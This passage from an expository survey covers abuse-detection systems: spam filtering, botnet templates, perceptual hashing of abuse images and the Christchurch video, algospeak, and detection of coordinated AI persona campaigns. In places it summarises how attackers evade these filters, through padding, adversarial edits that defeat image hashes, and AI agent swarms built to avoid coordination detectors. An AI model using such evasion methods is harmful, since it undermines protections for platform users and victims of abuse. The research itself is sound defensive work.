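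Padding messages with random dictionary words could backfire by making them look more like spam, partly because so many spammers were already doing it. But padding can also harm honest users by distorting what a filter learns and making it block more legitimate mail, as happened in an experiment discussed in Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006).

The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. They added padded spam to the training data, gave it extra weight and tested the filters on 5,000 other messages. Before retraining, padding had reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and 99.9%. After retraining, the amount of padded spam they blocked was at least 99.8% of the amount of ordinary spam they had originally blocked. But the test padding came from the same word lists as the padding in the new training data, so the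 experiment shows only that a filter can recover from a known trick.

### Spam from templates

Blacklists of known spam-sending computers pushed spammers towards *botnets*, networks of compromised computers under one operator's control. *The Underground Economy of Spam* cites figures from the security company Symantec showing that spam made up more than 89% of all email in 2010 and that botnets sent about 88% of that spam. Dark Reading reported that a single botnet, Cutwail, sent 87.7 billion messages between 30 July and 25 August of that year.

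Botnet operators gave templates to the computers they controlled. A template works like a form letter, with some fixed text and gaps for random characters or phrases from a list. Each computer fills in the gaps itself, so nearly every message can be different. In one pharmacy campaign, the Storm botnet produced almost 350 million messages from nine templates.

Pitsillidis and colleagues built Judo, a system that works out the template from the messages. They ran captured spam programs in a contained environment and collected the messages the programs tried to send. Judo looks for pieces of text that appear in every message in the same order, examines what fills the gaps between them, and produces a pattern that any mail filter can check messages against.

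Judo has to decide whether it has already seen every phrase in a list. Suppose it has examined m messages, and the rarest phrase so far appeared in a share f of them. The probability that it has missed another phrase at least as common is at most

(1 − f / (1 + f))^m

If the rarest phrase appears in 1% of messages, Judo needs about 463 messages to bring this probability below 1%, the researchers' limit. Until then, it accepts any characters of a suitable type in that gap. It discards any pattern with neither fixed text nor a complete list, because it could block legitimate mail.

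The researchers first tested Judo on 10,676 real Storm templates. Patterns learned from 1,000 messages per template caught all the spam from the malware and pharmacy campaigns. For 99% of the templates that promoted cheap shares, they missed at most 0.22% of messages. With only 50 messages per template, the average miss rate was still 0.06% for the malware and pharmacy templates, but 57% for the share tips, which were very short and consisted almost entirely of phrases from long lists.

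A more realistic test used four other botnets. Judo built its patterns from spam sent by one computer in each botnet, then filtered spam from other computers in the same botnet. When it built each new pattern from 100 messages, it missed between 0.13% and 1.13% of the spam, counting spam that arrived before a pattern was ready. Holding back mail until another 500 messages had arrived cut the miss rate to zero for two of the botnets. No pattern matched any of the more than one million legitimate messages tested. A commercial filter on the researchers' university network caught only 7.5% of a sample of spam from Gheg, one of the four botnets.

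Once a filter has the template, millions of variants are effectively one message, and sending more of them gains the spammer almost nothing. This was possible because botnets were centrally directed. All the computers in a botnet used the same few templates, so capturing one computer revealed what the others would send.

The patterns were useless against any other spam, and a botnet with many templates in use at once would have been harder to follow. Pitsillidis and colleagues expected spammers to adapt but thought that more variety would make their spam less effective, because a sales pitch has to stay readable and its link has to work.

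Language models probably make it easier to vary spam, since they can write a fluent new pitch for every message. Without fixed wording, a system like Judo would have little to find. The studies from this period can't show whether catch rates have fallen as a result. But even perfectly varied messages have to be sent from some computer, and the seller still needs a way to take payment.

### Judging the sender

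A mail server that uses a blacklist can refuse a message because of the internet address it came from, regardless of its content. *Authentication* lets the owner of a domain, such as a company's web address, specify which servers may send its mail. The receiving service can then record how much spam and how much legitimate mail each domain sends. This record, the domain's *sender reputation*, provides linkage that a spammer can't break by changing the wording.

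*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how quickly one blacklist added computers in the Storm botnet. Storm's operators relayed instructions through a layer of infected computers to others that sent the spam. The researchers ran eight of these relays themselves, so they could see the instructions and the delivery reports.

Of 40,864 computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% were on the blacklist at some point. Most of those were already listed when the researchers first saw them receive instructions, and half of those listed later were added within an hour and a half. More than three-quarters of the computers that were never listed had never reported a successful delivery, so a computer that sent enough spam to be useful was unlikely to stay off the blacklist for long.

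But Storm could replace the computers it lost. Some of its spam was meant to persuade people to run a program that would add their computer to the botnet. In two such campaigns, about one message in 265,000 and one in 178,000 got someone to run it. Kanich and colleagues estimated that this could add 3,500 to 8,500 computers a day.

Blacklists also protect only the services that use them. Many mail services accepted Storm's spam about as readily after the sending computer was blacklisted as before. Some spam also comes from servers that no one can reasonably block. Pitsillidis and colleagues found that about 16% of the messages one busy mail server classified as spam in September 2009 came from servers with a good reputation. One webmail provider sent nearly half of these, and blocking it would also have blocked mail from its honest customers.

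Variants may also share links. An earlier study of Storm, cited by Pitsillidis and colleagues, found that the domains in Storm's templates appeared on a blacklist 18 minutes later on average. But domains are cheap to replace, and some spam, such as stock tips, doesn't need a link.

### What the spam earned

Graham had predicted that good enough filters would end spam by making it unprofitable. To find out how profitable it was, Kanich and colleagues altered some of Storm's instructions so that the links in its spam led to harmless copies of the advertised sites. They counted a visit to the pharmacy's purchase page as a sale, although nobody could buy anything.

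| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Sales | 28 | 0.000008% |

The researchers also had Storm send spam to their own test accounts. Gmail put about 68 of every million pharmacy messages in the inbox, Yahoo put about 17 there, and Hotmail put none. They warned against ranking the services based on one short campaign.

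If every recipient had had Gmail's filtering, only about 24,000 of the 348 million messages would have reached an inbox, too few to explain 10,522 visits. Weaker filters elsewhere probably let through far more, although some people may also have followed links from their junk folders. A spammer who writes to everyone can make money from the least protected recipients, so the catch rate of the best services is a poor guide to whether spam is profitable.

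The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million messages. Spammers reportedly paid a little under $80 per million to hire a botnet, so a customer paying that price would have lost money on this campaign. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's operators were selling the drugs themselves, which spared them the fee. They estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet's activity, so the whole campaign might have brought in $3.5 million a year if it had run continuously, before the operators' costs and the pharmacy's share.

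These estimates are rough. With only 28 sales, chance alone could have made the measured rate a third too high or too low. The researchers also cautioned strongly against applying it to other campaigns. Still, they thought profits might be thin enough for new defences to hurt spammers.

### Following the money

Filters reduce a spammer's income because fewer people see the advertisement. A defender can also try to prevent the sale itself. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of the business that would be hardest for spammers to replace.

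The researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010 and had automated browsers visit the sites. They then grouped similar pages and worked out which sales organisation was behind each shop selling drugs, imitation luxury goods or pirated software. These organisations ran the shops and usually paid spammers a commission of 30% to 50%. The researchers also placed more than 100 orders to see where the money went.

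They obtained payment details for 76 purchases, and 13 banks received the money. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised them. The 95% figure assumes that every shop in a sales organisation used the same bank, which was true of the test purchases with two small exceptions.

Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One company had registered almost 40% of the domains, but a spammer it cut off could easily buy new ones elsewhere for less than a dollar each. A thousand compromised computers cost between $5 and about $200, depending on their location. But opening a new account to accept card payments took days or weeks, and the researchers found no one who would provide one in under five days. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, many sellers were still using the same banks. Others had switched,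 but only one of the banks they switched to hadn't already appeared in the study.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served spammers. Investigators could identify a new bank with a few test purchases, faster than a seller could open another account. The researchers called this "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community". They didn't test the proposal, and they expected political resistance, although American card issuers had already stopped settling some online gambling payments. The proposal wouldn't stop spam that spreads malware or promotes shares, because those spammers don't need to take card payments.

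### Why spam is a favourable case for the defender

Mail providers have a great deal of evidence because many users report spam. These reports contain errors. Even a specialist in text classification made some when he tested himself on his own mail, getting 99.84% right, according to Hayes. But a provider with enough reports can tolerate some mistakes.

Pitsillidis and colleagues observed that defenders had successfully pooled lists of spam-sending addresses, but that attempts to exchange samples of mail had made little progress. Privacy was one obstacle, and AI companies might face it too if they wanted to compare suspicious requests, since they would have to show each other what their users had written.

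Spammers also can't avoid giving the defender examples, because they earn so little per message that they have to send a great many. Even if Judo needed 1,000 messages to learn a template, that was only one in every 350,000 the pharmacy campaign sent. Graham estimated that deleting a missed message takes the recipient about a second. A filter that misses the first 100 variants while it learns to recognise the rest can therefore be an excellent spam filter, though it would be a poor defence against attackers who need only one success.

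## Matching known abusive images and video

Judo had to infer a spammer's template from the messages generated from it, but with abusive images and video, the defender often has the original file. Someone has already found it and confirmed what it shows, so the filter only has to recognise copies, including slightly changed ones. Online services use this method mainly against child sexual abuse material and terrorist videos.

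### Fingerprints, distances and thresholds

Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the standard perceptual hash for child abuse material. Microsoft licenses it free of charge, largely to organisations that deal directly with such material, and little about how it works is public. PDQ, which Facebook released openly in August 2019, is easier to study. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) describes how PDQ works and reports tests of it on police files.

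PDQ reduces an image to a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that describe its broad patterns. It replaces each number with a 1 if it is above the median of all 256 numbers, and with a 0 otherwise. To compare two images, a program counts the positions where their ones and zeros differ, which is called the *Hamming distance*. A copy should have a distance close to 0 from its original, while two unrelated images should differ in about 128 of the 256 positions. PDQ's developers recommend treating a distance of 30 or less as a match.

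Unlike with the fraud scores described earlier, a higher threshold here blocks more. It catches more heavily altered copies, but also more images that only look similar.

A false match is unlikely to occur by chance at a threshold of 30. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) compared about 50 million random pairs from a collection of a million photographs. Under PDQ the average distance was 128 with a standard deviation of about 8, almost exactly what you would get by counting heads in 256 coin tosses, so the threshold is about 12 standard deviations below the average. The closest pair was only 10 apart, but these were probably two nearly identical photographs, since the researchers had removed only exact duplicates. Some other algorithms are much worse at telling images apart, including one that gave the same fingerprint to 5,527 different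 images.

False matches also become more likely as the list of forbidden images grows, because the filter compares each upload with every entry. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) therefore defines the false positive rate as the chance that an innocent image matches at least one entry. The repeated-attempt formula applies here, with each entry on the defender's list counting as one attempt. If the chance of matching any one entry were one in a trillion and errors were independent, a list of 12 million entries would match about one innocent image in 83,000. A service that received a billion images a day would wrongly flag about 12,000 of them. Fifty million comparisons are far too few to measure a chance this small. Partly for such reasons, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends human review of potential matches, and *Re-purposing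 Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) considers review necessary for any perceptual hash.

### What tests imply about error rates

Dalins and colleagues, of the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, tested PDQ on 225,887 images from ten child abuse investigations. When they converted the images to other file formats, 99.96% of the copies stayed within the threshold of 30. PDQ also matched most resized copies. But it missed just over half of the copies after one of the more intrusive edits, and even more after some others. To catch those, the police would have needed several hashes per image and a threshold of nearly 60, which the researchers expected to produce many more false matches. Facebook's video-matching algorithm showed a similar pattern on 3,366 files.

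The catch rate of a perceptual hash can be nearly 100% for copies with the changes that websites make automatically and below 50% for copies with other changes. A single catch rate is therefore of little use unless the tester also reports how the copies had been changed.

Average distances can also hide failures. When McKeown and Buchanan enlarged 250,000 images, the copies were on average about 6 positions away from their originals under PDQ, but the worst copy was about 118 away, nearly as far as an unrelated image. Almost every combination of algorithm and edit had at least one such failure, and earlier research had found that particular algorithms handle particular kinds of picture badly. This suggests that a hash's errors are correlated, so someone who happens to have a difficult image may get many copies of it through. But an image that one algorithm handles badly may be easy for another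 of a different design, which is a reason to use two.

Those tests used simple edits that an ordinary user might make. Jain and colleagues studied an attacker who tailors the changes to each image and can compute its hash as often as necessary. In their tests of five algorithms, more than 99.9% of the images escaped matching while still looking much the same. The changes varied so much that adding the altered images to the list would probably not have helped. Loosening the matching threshold enough to make the attack harder would probably flag more than a billion images a day on a large messaging service.

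This finding applies most directly to *client-side scanning*, in which the user's device computes the hash before encrypting a message. A platform that computes hashes on its own servers reveals less to attackers, which may make their attacks much less successful. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight hashes in which attackers who knew everything about the system succeeded 98.6% of the time on average, while those without access to its internal workings succeeded 20.6% of the time. PhotoDNA's restricted licence probably protects it in this way, but also kept McKeown and Buchanan from testing it.

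Sun and colleagues also built a defence that works with existing hashes. Before a platform publishes an image, the system makes invisible changes to it so that later copies are easier to match. When someone uploads a possible copy, the system adds random noise to both images, compares them, repeats this many times and uses the majority result. The defence cut the two success rates to 11.8% and 1.3%, and unrelated images matched about as rarely as before.

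The repeated comparisons also allow a mathematical guarantee. If at least a share p of the noisy comparisons find a match, where p is more than half, then no change to the upload smaller than

σ × Φ^(−1)(p)

can reverse the verdict. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ^(−1) is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. The guarantee does not extend to ordinary edits such as resizing, which can alter every pixel at once. Nor does this use of randomness create the danger described earlier, where each new attempt gets a fresh chance of passing, because a majority of many comparisons will nearly always come out the same way.

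Half of this defence, the hardening, requires the platform to process the original before anyone else has it. A photographer could submit copyrighted work for this, but people who make child abuse images won't submit theirs. The noisy comparisons could still help with such images, but the figures are for both halves combined and don't show how much.

### How companies share their lists

Companies can exchange fingerprints without exchanging the images themselves. This avoids much of the difficulty that stopped mail providers from pooling samples of spam, and it lets defenders learn from each other, as attackers do. Once one company identifies a new variant, the others can block it even if they have never seen it.

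In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) maintains a list of this kind. Its analysts review an image or video at least three times before they add its hash. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, added 317,101 new images and videos to its list that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Several companies also supply matching tools. *CaseLinker* (2026) mentions Google's CSAI Match, which extends matching to video, and Meta's Hash Matcher Actioner, which helps services share and use lists.

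In 2016, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Facebook announced a shared hash database for terrorist content. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, manages it. By early 2019, it contained more than 100,000 images and videos, and at least 13 companies used it, according to Just Security's *Scramble to Erase New Zealand Attack Videos Exposes Pitfalls Too*.

Matching is worthwhile because most reported files are repeats. In 2025 NCMEC received 21.3 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, almost all from online companies. The companies' reports contained 29.4 million images, of which 13.9 million were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were unique, so about 62% of the files were repeats. One child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. The 62% figure probably overstates the share of repeats in circulation,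 because companies find known files more easily than new ones.

Matching at upload also avoids the delay of removing files later. When NCMEC sent companies notices about material on their services in 2025, removal took an average of 2.6 days. But using its list is voluntary, and only 78 of the more than 2,000 companies registered to report to NCMEC receive it. Some of the others may use different lists. If a service doesn't check uploads, an abuser can post known files there without altering them.

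### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Rosen gave the company's account in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. The broadcast had fewer than 200 views while it was live, and no viewer reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. The original video had about 4,000 views in total before Facebook removed it, and by then somebody had posted a link to a copy on the forum 8chan.

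Facebook computed a hash of the original so that it could automatically remove visually similar uploads. In the first 24 hours it removed about 1.5 million copies, more than 1.2 million of them at upload and about 300,000 after people had posted them. Of the copies it found, Facebook therefore caught about 80% at upload. The true rate was lower because Facebook missed some copies, but nobody knows how many. If it missed another 300,000, for example, the rate would have been 67%.

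Catching 80% of the copies reduced the number of people who saw the video, but it failed to keep the video off Facebook. Many of the uploaders needed only one copy to stay up.

Sonderby's *Update on New Zealand* reported that Facebook shared more than 800 visually distinct variants of the video with other companies through the GIFCT database. Each variant had an average of about 1,900 known copies, of which about 375 got past the filter, although the numbers must have varied enormously between variants. As with the misspellings in Hayes's spam, people used far fewer variants than were possible. Adding a variant to the list could stop many later copies, whereas the individually tailored images in Jain and colleagues' experiment would each have needed their own entry.

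Some of the copies had changed so much visually that Facebook's system no longer recognised them, but they still shared a soundtrack, just as the scam advertisements shared Martin Wolf's face. The company therefore added audio matching, which was then experimental. Rosen gives no figure for how many copies it caught.

Only some of the uploaders were trying to beat the filter. Rosen describes a core group that worked together to keep uploading versions edited to escape detection. A much broader set of people shared copies they had received or captured, in so many different ways that they unintentionally made matching harder. Some wanted to promote the killer's actions, some were curious, and others wanted to condemn the violence. Television channels also broadcast the video, and websites published their own versions to attract visitors.

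So a defender can face a great many variants even when the people uploading them aren't coordinating. Linking the accounts would have helped against the core group, but most of the other uploaders had nothing in common except the video. Rosen contrasts the episode with official Islamic State propaganda, which Facebook's matching had handled well. Committed followers circulated that material, but news organisations didn't rebroadcast it and few other people shared it.

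YouTube had similar trouble, with uploads peaking at about one copy a second. According to Just Security, the platforms suspended human review of flagged videos and stopped users from searching by upload date, among other emergency measures.

### Material that has no fingerprint

A hash list contains only material that people have already found, reviewed and added. The hash of a newly made abuse image is no closer to the entries on the list than the hash of an innocent photograph, so the filter lets the image through however well the hash works. For the same reason, hash matching could not detect the Christchurch broadcast while it was live.

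AI image generators greatly enlarge this gap, because each request can produce a new picture. Adding that picture to the list stops copies of it but not the next new picture. The work of reviewing each image also becomes harder to justify. When NCMEC's analysts review an image three times, their work can stop 1,000 later copies if the image spreads that widely, but it prevents nothing if the person who generated the image never shares it. Offenders also use AI to alter older abuse images, and whether a hash still matches the result depends on how much of the original remains.

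Counts of AI-generated material are rising, but they need careful reading. The IWF counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The increase was in videos. The IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026) counts 3,443 of them, more than 260 times as many as the year before. The IWF classed 65% of these videos as the most severe form of abuse, compared with 43% of videos of real children.

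*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. But the IWF's totals imply that it found about 7,000 in 2024, so the number of still images fell by roughly a third in 2025 before it rose again. The pace in early 2026 was still well above that of 2024. The charity warns that its data reflect its own work, including its searches, and don't measure how common the material is worldwide. *AI CSAM Report 2026* (IWF, 2026) adds that AI-generated material is still a relatively small proportion of all the IWF's reports.

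Reports to NCMEC with some connection to generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025. However, 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services. These concerned possible abuse material in AI training data and contained nothing that investigators could act on. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the rest. More than 145,000 reports concerned people who used AI on an existing abuse file without any text prompt, over 30,000 concerned attempts to generate material from an uploaded file and a prompt, and more than 7,000 concerned people who generated or possessed AI-made material. Another 133,000 or more contained no explanation of how AI was used.

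Companies also seem to have difficulty recognising the new material, or at least labelling it. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated. The reporting companies had marked just over 11,000 files that way.

A service needs a learned classifier to find material that nobody has seen before. Thorn, an American non-profit organisation, develops such classifiers for child abuse material. Classifiers make more mistakes than matching does on exact or nearly exact copies, so people have to check what they flag. But once reviewers confirm a new image, its hash can go on the list, and matching can then find later copies with little effort. NCMEC uses hashes to keep known files away from its staff so that they can concentrate on newer ones. Another reason to do this, according to Dalins and colleagues, is that repeated exposure to such images harms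 the police and analysts who have to look at them.

A company that runs an image generator can compare the pictures users upload with a hash list, which may catch someone who tries to alter a known abuse image. But nearly everything the model produces is new, so it won't match a hash list, no matter how many companies share the list. A monitor of the model's output therefore has to rely mainly on a classifier.

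Classifiers also have gaps. Facebook's did not flag the Christchurch broadcast, and Rosen explained that training one takes many thousands of examples, which don't exist for attacks like this. Videos of shooting games can look similar to a real attack. If the system had flagged thousands of these, reviewers might have missed a real attack among them, which is the base-rate problem again. Rosen said that delaying all live broadcasts, as some people suggested, wouldn't solve the problem because there are millions a day, and that it would slow down the user reports that help Facebook alert emergency services.

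### News reports and evidence of war crimes

A hash can show that a file is a copy of a forbidden one, but not why someone posted it. Facebook banned the Christchurch video even when people shared it to raise awareness or a news report included only a segment. The Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of human rights abuses, reported that YouTube's automated tools had removed more than 100,000 of its videos. Just Security cites this case and argues that automatic removal threatens journalism, research and the documentation of abuses.

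A stricter threshold would do little about this, because the match is often correct, and the news programme does contain the forbidden footage. The objectors dispute the decision to treat every copy alike. That decision is fairly uncontroversial for child sexual abuse material, since there is hardly ever a good reason to post it. But a matching system that works very well for that material can cause real harm when companies apply it to terrorist videos, which people sometimes post for good reasons such as news reporting.

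Just Security also objects to the secrecy of the GIFCT database. As of 2019, outsiders didn't know what it contained, how often it was wrong or how many people had appealed. Companies had concentrated on the Islamic State and al-Qaeda, so Muslims and people from Muslim-majority countries were the most likely to lose posts, whether or not the removals were justified. A mistake in a shared database can spread to every company that uses it.

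One reply is that some material is harmful enough to justify the losses. In The Atlantic's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating* (2019), Daphne Keller, then at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, said companies can either use human judgement or decide that removing the material and sparing reviewers from trauma matter enough to accept losing some legal and important speech. Just Security concedes that YouTube's suspension of human review may have been appropriate after Christchurch, but opposes making it the general rule.

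The other reply is to keep the lists and supervise them better. Just Security calls for independent audits and quarterly reports on removals, errors and appeals. Reviewing each file three times, as NCMEC does, helps prevent wrong entries, but someone still has to look at a post to judge whether its use of a correctly listed terrorist video is legitimate. On the first day after the Christchurch attack, copies of the video appeared at an average rate of 17 a second, so spending 30 seconds on each would have required more than 500 reviewers working at the same time.

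## Influence campaigns and banned vocabulary

An edited copy of a forbidden video still has to show the same events, but people can agree to replace a forbidden word with a new one that means the same thing. Online communities have done this without a leader. Governments and companies also run networks of fake accounts. Their posts may contain nothing forbidden, in which case a filter that judges one post at a time won't catch them.

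### Instagram's banned tags

In 2012 Instagram stopped showing search results for some tags used to promote eating disorders and attached warnings to others. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology studied the community's response in 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports that 17 restricted tags had an average of about 40 altered spellings each, or nearly 700 in all. Posts with altered tags got 15% to 30% more engagement, such as likes and comments, than posts with the original tags. They also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than the wider community did.

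The article's full title also says the bans made things worse, but the study can't establish that. The people who learned a new spelling were probably the most committed members, and they may have been more active even before the bans. If casual users left, the average post could have received more likes while fewer people saw the material overall. But the bans clearly didn't break up the community.

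*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up study of more than two million posts, found that altered spellings became more common over time and moved further from the originals. Newcomers drove much of the change. The spellings may also have signaled membership, since distinctive language helps communities build solidarity and set themselves apart. Some of the variation might therefore have continued even if Instagram had lifted the bans.

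A tag is useful only if other members can find it, which limits how quickly a crowd can change its vocabulary. Newcomers learned the new tags by reading posts, and moderators can do the same. Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable but showing links to organisations that offer help, or having the search box suggest terms related to recovery. People would then have less reason to change the spelling of their tags.

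This substitute vocabulary later became known as *algospeak*. Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators about it for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023). The creators mostly used it to protect videos they thought TikTok would restrict unfairly. Strange misspellings revealed spam in Graham's email, but they are much weaker evidence of abuse on a platform where wrongful removals have led honest users to misspell words too.

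### Why platforms began to look at behaviour

An influence campaign often tries to make one organisation's opinion look like the opinion of many people. A post that praises a minister breaks no rule, even if 300 accounts post something similar. The campaign deceives readers about who is behind the accounts, which no single post reveals. Platforms therefore began to look for *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*. According to *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026), such campaigns often aim to promote a narrative, push dissenting voices aside or fake grassroots support.

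Many early detection tools looked for automated accounts, or bots. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) points out that bot detectors examine one account at a time and reveal automation but not intent. Many accounts in a campaign also belong to people. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) reports that in two of three sets of coordinated accounts, most accounts had bot-detector scores typical of humans.

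Language models can help both detectors and bots. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research from 2019 to 2024. Some studies that used language models for detection reported accuracy above 98% under test conditions. Another found that up to 29.6% of bots enhanced with language models evaded detection.

### From a shared trace to a cluster

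Pacheco and colleagues developed a four-step method for finding accounts that resemble each other too closely, whether or not the accounts are automated.

The investigator first guesses what the accounts might share, such as images, links, hashtags or posting times. This shared feature is called the *trace*. The investigator then leaves out accounts with little activity, because two accounts that each posted a single picture could easily match by chance.

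The program then records which accounts used which traces. It gives popular traces less weight because sharing something popular isn't suspicious. A common method multiplies the number of times an account used a trace by log(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the trace. Among 10,000 accounts, a message that 5,000 of them retweeted counts about a tenth as much as one that only ten retweeted.

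Next, the program compares every pair of accounts. One measure, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of traces that two accounts share by the number that either used. If each account posted ten images and they had eight in common, the coefficient is 8/12, or 67%. The program links only the most similar pairs, such as the top 1%.

Finally, it extracts the clusters, which are sets of accounts connected to each other directly or through other members. Pacheco and colleagues recommend that a person then inspect each cluster, because the method can't show whether the coordination is malicious.

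They tried this on tweets about the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, using images as the trace. The program described each image by its colours, so that slightly changed versions still matched, much as they would with a perceptual hash. It found three clusters with 315 accounts in total, one supporting the protests and two opposing them.

Another test used account names as the trace, because Twitter let an account take a name that another had given up. In March 2017, 23 accounts took the same name within five days. The name had been in the news two years earlier over an offensive tweet about President Obama, and the researchers suspected that someone was trying to keep the persona alive. Twitter eventually banned the name, but 21 of the 23 accounts were still active when the researchers checked. Linking the accounts through the name would have let Twitter act on all of them.

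The weakest part of the method is deciding how much similarity is too much. Keeping the top 1% of links always leaves some suspects, even if nobody is coordinating. Large datasets also produce many chance resemblances: the 2,945 accounts in the Hong Kong data form about 4.3 million pairs, so a one-in-a-million coincidence would occur about four times. Pacheco and colleagues planned to add a statistical test comparing the links with those in randomly shuffled data.

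### The forecast about AI personas

Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI agents could remove the resemblance that such methods depend on. In the swarms they describe, each agent keeps its own identity and memory and varies its tone and content while working towards a shared goal. The agents respond to events in real time, work across several platforms and need little human oversight. An operator could run thousands of them, and they could test many versions of a message and pass on the most successful, which is the shared learning described earlier.

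Much of this is a forecast, and the article calls the harms to democracy conditional. Its evidence is that language models have shifted deeply held beliefs in laboratory studies and that AI-made forgeries appeared in election campaigns in 2024. Neither shows that a swarm with all of these abilities has influenced the public.

Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, the article's main historical example, failed in some respects. Researchers found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and they detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits of such human-run operations by making them cheaper and faster. But if the main problem was that few people were paying attention, cheaper writing wouldn't necessarily solve it.

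Some evidence suggests that AI agents also leave the usual traces of coordination. According to research cited in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, agents without direct human control can reproduce the coordination patterns seen in real campaigns. Agents that can vary their behaviour may not do so unless told to.

Schroeder and colleagues aim to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover, since they don't expect any defence to be foolproof. They propose that platforms continuously scan for improbable coordination and submit to public audits. A platform that judges behaviour instead of content could avoid deciding what is true. They also suggest testing detectors on simulated swarms and giving users optional tools that label or hide suspicious posts. Platforms profit from engagement, which fake accounts can inflate, so regulators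 might need to impose financial penalties, such as excluding a platform from advertising markets.

The article acknowledges weaknesses in these ideas. Swarms could learn to imitate genuine movements, or file false reports to mislead the labelling tools. Governments could also use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively. Another proposal is for defensive AI agents to send clearly labelled counter-messages. The article considers this perhaps the most dangerous proposal, because a government could use it to suppress dissent.

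### Planting campaigns in real data

Detectors are hard to test on a real platform because nobody knows for certain which accounts are coordinated. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) solved this by planting their own campaigns in a collection of real messages. The messages came from 195 public Telegram channels, which broadcast to subscribers, and covered the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran in 2025.

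Each planted campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. For each channel, a language model wrote roughly ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts that promoted an invented claim. The researchers tested 20 types of campaign and generated each one three times. They never published any of the posts on Telegram.

They measured detection by the *AUC*, the probability that a detector gives a random campaign channel a higher score than a random ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The detectors for identical text, shared links and simultaneous posting worked very well on campaigns that left the trace each one looked for, but were close to chance or uninformative on the others. For example, the identical-text detector's AUC was between 0.36 and 0.53 when every channel wrote its own version. This supports Schroeder and colleagues' warning about older detectors.

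A detector that compared the meaning of posts, even across languages, did much better. It had an AUC of 1.00 for every campaign in which each channel promoted the claim four times a day, and at least 87% of the channels it ranked highest belonged to the campaign. Rewording a claim didn't hide it from this detector, because a campaign has to keep making the same point.

It was much less useful against quieter campaigns, in which each channel promoted a vague claim once a day. The AUC was still 0.94 or 0.87, depending on the writing style, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found an average of one campaign channel or fewer. Campaign channels scored higher than most ordinary channels, but not the ordinary channels that most resembled each other. This is the base-rate problem again, with up to 195 ordinary channels and only ten campaign channels.

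An operator whose channels each posted a quarter as often would need four times as many channels to publish the same number of posts. This extra burden is roughly what Schroeder and colleagues want a defence to impose, although the TeleTwin experiments didn't test whether a larger number of less active channels would be easier to find.

The study also shows that detectors are hard to test on simulated swarms. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram in which AI agents imitated 100 of the real channels, then planted campaigns there too. Every detector failed, and even the one that compared meanings had an AUC of only about 0.6. The agents all reacted to the same news in similar ways, and the typical ordinary channel looked about 40 times as coordinated as its real counterpart.

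A platform that relied on such a simulation could therefore reject a detector that works well on real posts. The result also suggests that campaigns may become harder to distinguish on real platforms if more ordinary users write with AI, because their posts may become more alike.

These results come from one language model, Qwen2.5-72B, which was about two years old at the time. A simple classifier could distinguish its posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96, so its writing style might also have exposed the campaigns. Posts from newer models may be harder to recognise.

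### Looking for the effect

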